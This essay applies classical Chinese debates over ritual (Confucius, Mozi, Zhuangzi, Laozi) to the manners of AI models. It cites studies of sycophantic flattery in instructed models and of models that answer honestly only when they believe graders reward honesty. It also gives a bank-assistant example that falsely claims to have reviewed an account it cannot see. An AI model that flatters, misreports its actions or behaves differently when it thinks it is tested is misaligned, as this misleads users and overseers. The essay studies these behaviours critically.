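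Suppose the cake deserves *s* stars out of five. The model gives each possible remark *u* a score:

*U*(*u*) = *a* · ln P(*s* | *u*) + *b* · E(stars | *u*) + *c* · ln P(φ | *u*)

The weight *a* is for informing the listener, and its term rises with the probability that she infers the true rating. The weight *b* is for her feelings, and its term is the average number of stars she will infer, assuming that more stars make her happier. The weight *c* is for how the speaker appears. He wants to project a balance φ between informing and being kind, where 1 means caring only about informing and 0 only about kindness, and the term rises with the probability that the listener sees that balance in him. The speaker chooses remarks with probability proportional to e^(α*U*), so a larger α makes him more likely to choose the remark with the highest score.

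In an invented example, Nadia has baked a cake that deserves two stars. The table gives her likely reactions to three remarks.

| Remark | Chance she infers two stars | Average stars she infers | Chance she thinks the speaker balances truth and kindness | Chance she thinks he mainly wants to be kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad" | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "It wasn't great" | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
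| "It was great" | 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

A courteous friend has the weights *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.3, and wants to appear balanced. "It wasn't great" scores 0.5 ln 0.40 + 0.2 × 2.3 + 0.3 ln 0.60, or about −0.15. "It was bad" scores −0.74 and "It was great" scores −1.63, so he will probably say "It wasn't great."

A flatterer puts a weight of 0.1 on Nadia knowing the truth, 0.1 on her feelings and 0.8 on appearing kind. For him the three remarks score −2.32, −1.15 and −0.12, in the order of the table, so he will almost certainly tell her that her cake was great.

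Murthy and colleagues propose that sycophancy can be identified by an appearance of kindness combined with a high weight on appearance and low weights on both informing the listener and the listener's feelings. They found this pattern in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI when they told the models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. The pattern was stronger when the models reasoned briefly before answering. These models were following an instruction, so the result does not show that they flatter people without being told to. People who were trying to be both informative and kind also put a high weight on appearance (0.54), so a high weight is a sign of sycophancy only in combination with the other weights.

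One remark is not enough to identify a flatterer. A soft-hearted friend who gives most weight to Nadia's feelings would also say the cake was great, so researchers have to estimate the weights from many choices. The formula also defines kindness narrowly, as how pleased Nadia is with the verdict. If she is about to bake the same cake for her brother's wedding, a friend with ren would make sure she knew it wasn't great.

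### Telling courtesy from ingratiation

Suppose Owen had agreed to collect his sister Ruth from hospital after an operation. He went to a barbecue first and arrived two hours late, and now she won't speak to him. He asks an assistant whether she is overreacting. It could reply in any of these ways:

- **Ingratiating.** "You did turn up, and that counts for a lot. It's healthy to make time for friends. Ruth may just need some space."
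- **Courteous.** "I can see this is bothering you. But Ruth had just had an operation and waited two hours, so I don't think she's overreacting. I'd ring her and apologise."
- **Blunt.** "No, she isn't. Apologise."

The first two replies are both warm, and Owen may well prefer the first. The last two give the same verdict. A developer can tell courtesy from ingratiation by varying one thing at a time and checking whether the verdict changes.

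One test is to ask for the answer in a formal style, then in the voice of an old friend. The wording should change, but the answer should still be that Owen owes Ruth an apology.

One test is to have Ruth describe the same events. If the model tells Owen that Ruth is overreacting and tells Ruth that Owen behaved badly, it is siding with whoever is asking. Germani and Spitale suggest similarly measuring how stable a model's answers are when someone slightly rewords the prompt.

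If Owen had instead been late because he stopped to help at a car crash, and had rung Ruth to tell her, the verdict should change. A model that always blamed the user would pass the first test and could seem admirably firm, but its criticism would be no more useful than flattery.

Checking a reply includes looking for what it leaves out, because a reply with no false sentences can still mislead Owen if it omits Ruth's two hours in the waiting room. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies in their experiments were less likely to mention the other person.

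Another test is to change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. If Owen gets an honest answer only when the model believes that graders reward honesty, the other tests may have measured how well it recognises that it is being tested.

Somebody also has to decide which verdict is right, and Analects 13.24 suggests that Owen's approval is not enough. Ruth's view matters, and so do the views of people with good judgement and no stake in the quarrel. They will sometimes disagree, and in a close case a model may reasonably answer that it can't tell who was right, provided it gives Owen and Ruth the same answer.

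The assistant can still choose when to bring up the barbecue. If Owen writes in tears from the hospital car park, it might first ask how Ruth is and whether he can drive safely. But before the conversation ends, it should give him the same information as the blunt reply would have.

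## Mohist and Daoist objections to ritual

The blunt reply to Owen was four words long and the courteous one was twenty-nine. Some of the extra words explained the reasons, but "I can see this is bothering you" contained nothing he didn't already know. Mozi, a rough contemporary of Confucius who may have been an artisan, would have asked what those words were for. He thought Confucian ritual wasted wealth and time. The Daoists, whose main early texts are the Laozi (also called the Daodejing) and the Zhuangzi, thought people could live together better with less ritual.

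Neither school wanted to abolish ritual altogether. Fraser (2012) points out in *The Limitations of Ritual Propriety* that most early critics attacked a particular ritual tradition, or the central place Confucians gave to ritual. Mozi insisted on sacrifices to ancestors and spirits.

### The cost of a funeral

*Simplicity in Funerals III*, a chapter of the Mozi on the Chinese Text Project, begins with what a good son does for his parents. If they are poor, he makes them richer; if the family is small, he enlarges it; and if it is in disorder, he restores order. A good ruler does the same for everyone. Mozi says that costly funerals and long mourning would be humane and right if they had these effects, but he argues that they have the opposite effects.

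Mozi objects that a commoner's funeral can use up everything his family owns and a lord's can empty the treasury. Hundreds of people might have to die to accompany an emperor. Custom also requires three years of mourning each for a ruler, father, mother, wife and eldest son. Mourners live in a hut, sleep on straw with a lump of earth for a pillow, and eat so little that they need a stick to walk. Meanwhile, farmers don't plant and officials miss court. Mozi compares seeking wealth this way to seeking a harvest by forbidding farming. Husbands and wives also sleep apart during mourning, so they have fewer children. And a state that becomes poor has only unclean cakes and wine to offer the spirits.

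Mozi would allow a coffin three inches thick, three shrouds, and a grave deep enough to contain the smell but not so deep that it reaches water. He would let mourners weep on the way to the burial and back, and then have them return to work.

Mozi's complaint that lavish burials impoverish families is still familiar. *"Moderation in Burials," 21st Century Version*, a post on Warp, Weft, and Way, relays a New York Times report that Chinese people had begun to call someone struggling with burial costs a "grave slave". In Wenling, five brothers took over the grounds of a high school for their mother's funeral, and thousands of people came to watch.

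An assistant's courtesies take far less time than the rituals the Mohists criticized, but they add up. Suppose each reply contains 30 words of preamble and apology, and users read 240 words a minute. A user then spends just over a minute reading these words in a conversation with nine replies. Across a million such conversations, users spend 18,750 hours on them, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person.

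The gains are harder to count. People in earlier studies found robots more likeable when the robots apologised, but Mozi would ask whether the apologies left anyone better off. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, a warm style made no significant difference to how people judged their disputes. Neither result provides a figure to compare with the nine years.

### What the count leaves out

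Mozi would probably have sided with Zigong against Confucius in Analects 3.17. Zigong wanted to stop the monthly offering of a lamb, which the state of Lu made to announce the new moon, but Confucius cared more about the li than about the lamb. According to traditional commentaries, Lu's dukes had stopped attending the ceremony, though officials still supplied the animal.

A common explanation of Confucius's view is that the lamb kept the ceremony in people's memory, so that a later duke could revive it. That is a real benefit, which Zigong did not consider. But the same defence could excuse any expense whose purpose people have forgotten, and its strength depends on how likely a duke is to revive the ceremony.

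An assistant that ends its replies with "Tell me if I've misunderstood you" does something similar, since hardly anyone answers. Suppose the line takes two seconds to read, and one user in 200 responds with a correction that saves 20 minutes of wasted work. The line then saves an average of six seconds per user, which is more than it takes to read, so it is worth keeping. "I hope this helps!" is quicker to read but doesn't invite a correction.

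Confucians also valued mourning practices that Mozi considered only harmful. In a passage of the Book of Rites that the University of Würzburg reproduces, a son stays in the mourning hut because his parent is now outside the home. He sleeps on rushes with a clod of earth for a pillow because his parent is in the ground. His discomfort expresses his grief.

Mozi prescribes a coffin three inches thick and three shrouds for everyone. Xunzi assigns the same burial to criminals and regards it as a terrible disgrace. A Mohist could answer that a thin coffin is disgraceful only while other people have thicker ones.

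Xunzi has a better argument for adorning the dead. A corpse soon becomes repulsive, and mourners who feel disgust may stop grieving. If they keep the body close for too long, they may also grow careless with it. Under the rites, mourners therefore dress the body and move it away in stages, so that they can keep treating it with respect. This purpose does not depend on rank or on any belief about spirits.

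Everyday manners can also protect people's feelings for each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Amy Olberding's idea that practising li makes the relationships people want more fruitful and less alienating. Similarly, if an assistant gets an answer wrong, a short apology may keep an annoyed user from dismissing the correction.

Mozi can hardly refuse to count such goods. The encyclopedia notes that the Mohists may have included filial devotion itself among the benefits to promote. Mozi's test therefore limits li but does not rule it out. Some mourning passes the test once we count grief and disgust, though fifteen years of it probably does not.

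### Mistaking habit for rightness

Mozi imagines a defender of costly funerals asking why Chinese gentlemen keep holding them if they are not the way of the sage-kings. He answers that people find their habits convenient and consider their customs right, and he gives three foreign examples.

East of Yue, the Kaishu ate their first-born sons for the good of the younger brothers. When a man died, they abandoned his widow because they believed nobody should live with a ghost's wife. South of Chu, dutiful children scraped the flesh from their parents' bones, threw it away and buried the bones. West of Qin, the Yiqu burned their dead parents and said the dead rose to the clouds in the smoke. All three peoples thought their customs were right, as Chinese gentlemen thought theirs were.

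Mozi's argument defeats the view that li is right merely because a community practises it, but it does less to show which customs are wrong. The Yiqu practised cremation, which many people now choose for themselves and which is cheap enough that Mozi's own test might favour it. He calls it heartless, but that may only reflect what he was used to. Confucians who think that yi (rightness) can correct li can accept the argument, since they do not rely on custom alone.

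The argument is a problem for language models, which learn their manners from what people usually write. "We apologise for any inconvenience" is common in customer-service text, so a model learns to produce it. Raters who have read the phrase hundreds of times may then score it as polite. The phrase's frequency and the raters' approval are poor evidence that it helps anyone. A developer could find out more by asking the inconvenienced customers whether it helped them.

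### What music is for

In *Gong Meng*, another chapter of the Mozi (Chinese Text Project), Mozi asks a Confucian why his school makes music, and the Confucian answers that music is for music's sake. Mozi replies that this is like saying houses are for houses' sake, when the proper answer is that they keep out the cold and heat and separate men from women.

Mozi also objects to the expense of music. In *Condemnation of Music I* (Chinese Text Project), he says that rulers tax people heavily to make bells and drums, although beating a drum does nothing to stop the strong from plundering the weak.

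The Confucian may have given a better answer than Mozi noticed. The same Chinese character can mean "music" or "joy", and *Episode 31 of This Is the Way* offers "for the sake of enjoying music" as an alternative translation. On that reading, the Confucian has named a purpose. Explanations also have to stop somewhere. If asked why people want to be warm, Mozi would soon have to say that it is simply better than being cold.

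Music can even pass a test of usefulness. In the Chinese Text Project's *Threefold Argument*, Cheng Fan tells Mozi that lords, officials and farmers used to rest from their work with music. He compares a life without it to a horse that never leaves its harness or a bow that nobody unstrings.

Mozi's question about what a practice is for is still worth asking developers. If an assistant praises every question, "because it's polite" explains no more than "houses are for houses' sake". A better answer would be that praise makes nervous users more likely to ask a second question, because this gives a purpose and someone can check whether it is true.

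Mozi similarly mocks Gong Mengzi for denying that spirits exist while wanting gentlemen to learn how to sacrifice to them. He compares this to learning the etiquette for guests when there are no guests. An assistant does much the same when it thanks users for their patience though they have not waited. The fault is in that particular courtesy, which an assistant that understood li would leave out.

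Gong Mengzi also compares a gentleman to a bell, which sounds only when struck. Mozi answers that a gentleman must warn a ruler of danger, or of an unjust war, even if nobody has consulted him. He adds that Gong Mengzi had offered his own opinion without being asked. Similarly, an assistant asked only to tidy a payroll spreadsheet should mention that three people are paid twice. Mencius and Xunzi also thought ministers should speak up when a ruler was going wrong, so Mozi's objection applies to servile manners and not to li in general.

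### Ritual and the loss of trust

Chapter 38 of the Laozi describes a decline in which people who lose the Way fall back on virtue, then on ren (humaneness), then on yi, and finally on ritual. In Fraser's translation, ritual is "the wearing thin of loyalty and trust and the beginning of disorder". The chapter also describes a man of ritual who, when people don't respond, rolls up his sleeves to drag them along.

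Ritual could be a symptom of lost trust or a cause of it. Two brothers who once shared a field on a handshake may need a written contract after a quarrel. The contract is a sign of the quarrel but did not cause it, and without the contract they might have to divide the field. Strangers have not yet had a chance to build trust, and polite forms can help them begin.

To refute the case for li, the Daoist would have to show that ritual generally erodes trust. It can do so when it replaces reliability. Suppose Mrs Lindqvist asks her bank's assistant, which cannot see her account, whether a payment has gone through. It replies, "Thank you for your question. Your peace of mind matters to us, and I have carefully reviewed your account. Everything is in order." A less ceremonious reply, such as "I can't see your payments, but the app lists them under Activity", would be more trustworthy. If Mrs Lindqvist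 later discovers that the payment failed, she may start to take the bank's courtesy as a sign that something is wrong.

The argument therefore applies to courtesy that hides a lack of trustworthiness. Developers can guard against this by scoring a reply's accuracy separately from its politeness, so that a polite tone cannot make up for a false statement.

The Laozi's remedy would be more drastic. In chapter 19, which the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, people recover filial love once they discard ren (benevolence) and yi (rightness). This assumes people have a natural goodness to return to. A language model has no settled manners before post-training, so removing that training would not uncover a kinder assistant.

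### The seabird and the monkey

In *Perfect Enjoyment*, chapter 18 of the Zhuangzi (Chinese Text Project), a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu. The marquis takes it to the ancestral temple, entertains it with court music, and serves it an ox, a sheep and a pig. The bird is too dazed and sad to eat or drink, and it dies within three days. The marquis had offered it what he would have liked himself, but the bird needed forests, lakes, eels and small fish.

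Chapter 14 makes a similar point about changing times. If someone dressed a monkey in the robes of the Duke of Zhou, whom Confucius revered, it would bite and tear at them until they were all off. The chapter compares the difference between past and present to that between the monkey and the duke. Fraser mentions another comparison from the same chapter, which likens following old customs to pushing a boat over dry land.

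A Confucian could say that the marquis was just a bad host, because li should suit the guest. People, unlike seabirds, can also grow into a custom, so a child who fidgets through court music may love it at thirty.

Fraser applies the objection to Xunzi, who thought the rituals of the early Zhou kings suited every age. Even if those rituals keep order, provide for people's needs and fit human nature, another set that is cheaper and more equal might do the same. Fraser concludes that Xunzi's reasons probably don't justify any particular code. This defeats Xunzi's claim for one permanent set of forms, but a Confucian who accepts gradual change, as Confucius did with the silk cap, can give up that claim and keep li.

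An assistant that uses the same courtesies with everyone repeats the marquis's mistake. A blind user with a screen reader may have to sit through a preamble that a sighted user would skip. A programmer asking a fortieth question probably wants only the corrected line of code. A message to another computer program may need no greeting at all.

Unlike the bird, users can say what they want, but many won't think to, so the assistant can also learn from what they do. If a user deletes the introductory sentence from three drafts in a row, the assistant should leave it out of the fourth.

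### The trodden foot

In chapter 23 of the Zhuangzi, the closer people are, the less ceremony they need. Someone who steps on a stranger's foot in the market apologises for his carelessness. An elder brother who steps on a younger one's foot comforts him, and a parent who steps on a child's foot does nothing.

In the Chinese Text Project's *The Revolution of Heaven*, Zhuangzi tells a minister that it is easy to be filial out of reverence, hard to be filial out of love, and harder still to forget one's parents. Such forgetting may be less heartless than it sounds. Fraser explains a similar use of "forgetting" elsewhere in the book as the ease of people who get on so well that they don't need to think about it, as one forgets a belt that fits.

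Li already allows some informality between people who are close. Confucius did not bow when a friend sent him a horse. But a Confucian would not want people to drop every form because they are close. A parent who broke a child's toe ought to say something, and some families stop thanking each other because they no longer notice what the others do.

The parent can also rely on years of meals and bedtimes to show that the step was an accident. An assistant has no such history, even if it remembers earlier conversations. If it overwrites a user's only copy of a report, it should say plainly what it did, apologise and try to recover the file. If it misspells a name during a long working session, it can just correct the spelling. The user can invite less ceremony, for instance by sending one-word replies, but the assistant should not treat the user as a friend just because it has called itself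 one.

So this argument also limits li. It is strongest against formal apologies between people who are close, and weakest when one person has done real harm or the other has had no chance to learn to trust them.

### Benefit or skill in place of set forms

Mozi would instead keep a courtesy only if it leaves people better off. A developer could apply this standard by removing an assistant's opening courtesies for half its users and comparing the two groups.

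Deciding what to compare is difficult. If the developer counts thumbs-up ratings, the test may reward flattery, as it did in OpenAI's withdrawn update. If the developer counts minutes of reading, the test will favour the shortest condolence letter. A standard of benefit does not settle how to weigh a widow's comfort against a minute of reading, so somebody has to decide. The test also works badly for a rare courtesy, such as the right way to tell a user that a relative's symptoms look serious, because there may be too few cases to measure.

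The Daoist alternative is to respond skilfully to each situation without set forms. Fraser finds an example in chapter 6 of the Zhuangzi. When Master Sanghu dies, two friends sit by his body. One plays a zither, and they sing that he has returned to what is genuine. Zigong, whom Confucius has sent to help with the funeral, asks whether it is li to sing in front of a corpse. The friends laugh and ask what he knows about the point of li.

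Fraser argues that their song is a real funeral rite, because they gather, acknowledge the death and honour their friend. He thinks such cases depend on a basic human ability to invent, join and change shared practices. That ability has to come before any code of ritual, because people who could not already cooperate could not learn one. He compares this to language, where people's ability to communicate explains how they came to have grammar, not the reverse.

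The comparison weakens Xunzi's claim that ritual is the origin of order, but people who already have ritual may still need it, as they now need grammar. The two friends also borrowed the song, the zither and the gathering from other people's funerals. If they had marked the death with an unfamiliar act, such as rearranging the dead man's shoes, Zigong might not have recognised it as a funeral.

The same chapter tells of Mengsun Cai, who feels no grief when his mother dies. He holds a slightly simplified version of the usual funeral, wails when others wail, and wins praise for how well he does it. Fraser suggests he is probably meeting the other mourners' expectations and soothing their distress. Responsive skill can therefore lead someone to follow custom when the people present need it.

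Fraser concedes that this flexible approach may be vague and hard to apply. The instruction "do what fits" would be even less use to a model than "match the tone to the relationship", because it does not say what has to fit what. The approach is also hard to audit, because testers have no custom to check an improvised response against. A model that wails when others wail could be doing so out of consideration, like Mengsun Cai, or to ingratiate itself, like the village worthy, and one conversation might not reveal which.

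Lack of feedback is a further problem. The Zhuangzi's most famous example of skill is Cook Ding, who cuts up an ox so smoothly that his knife never touches a joint. He can adjust each cut based on how the last one went, but an AI assistant that drafts a letter to a widow usually doesn't learn how she took it.

But Cook Ding had cut up oxen for years before he could work this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he still slows down and watches carefully at difficult places. An assistant could likewise improvise with a user who answers at once and can correct it, and keep closer to the customary form in a first letter to the widow.
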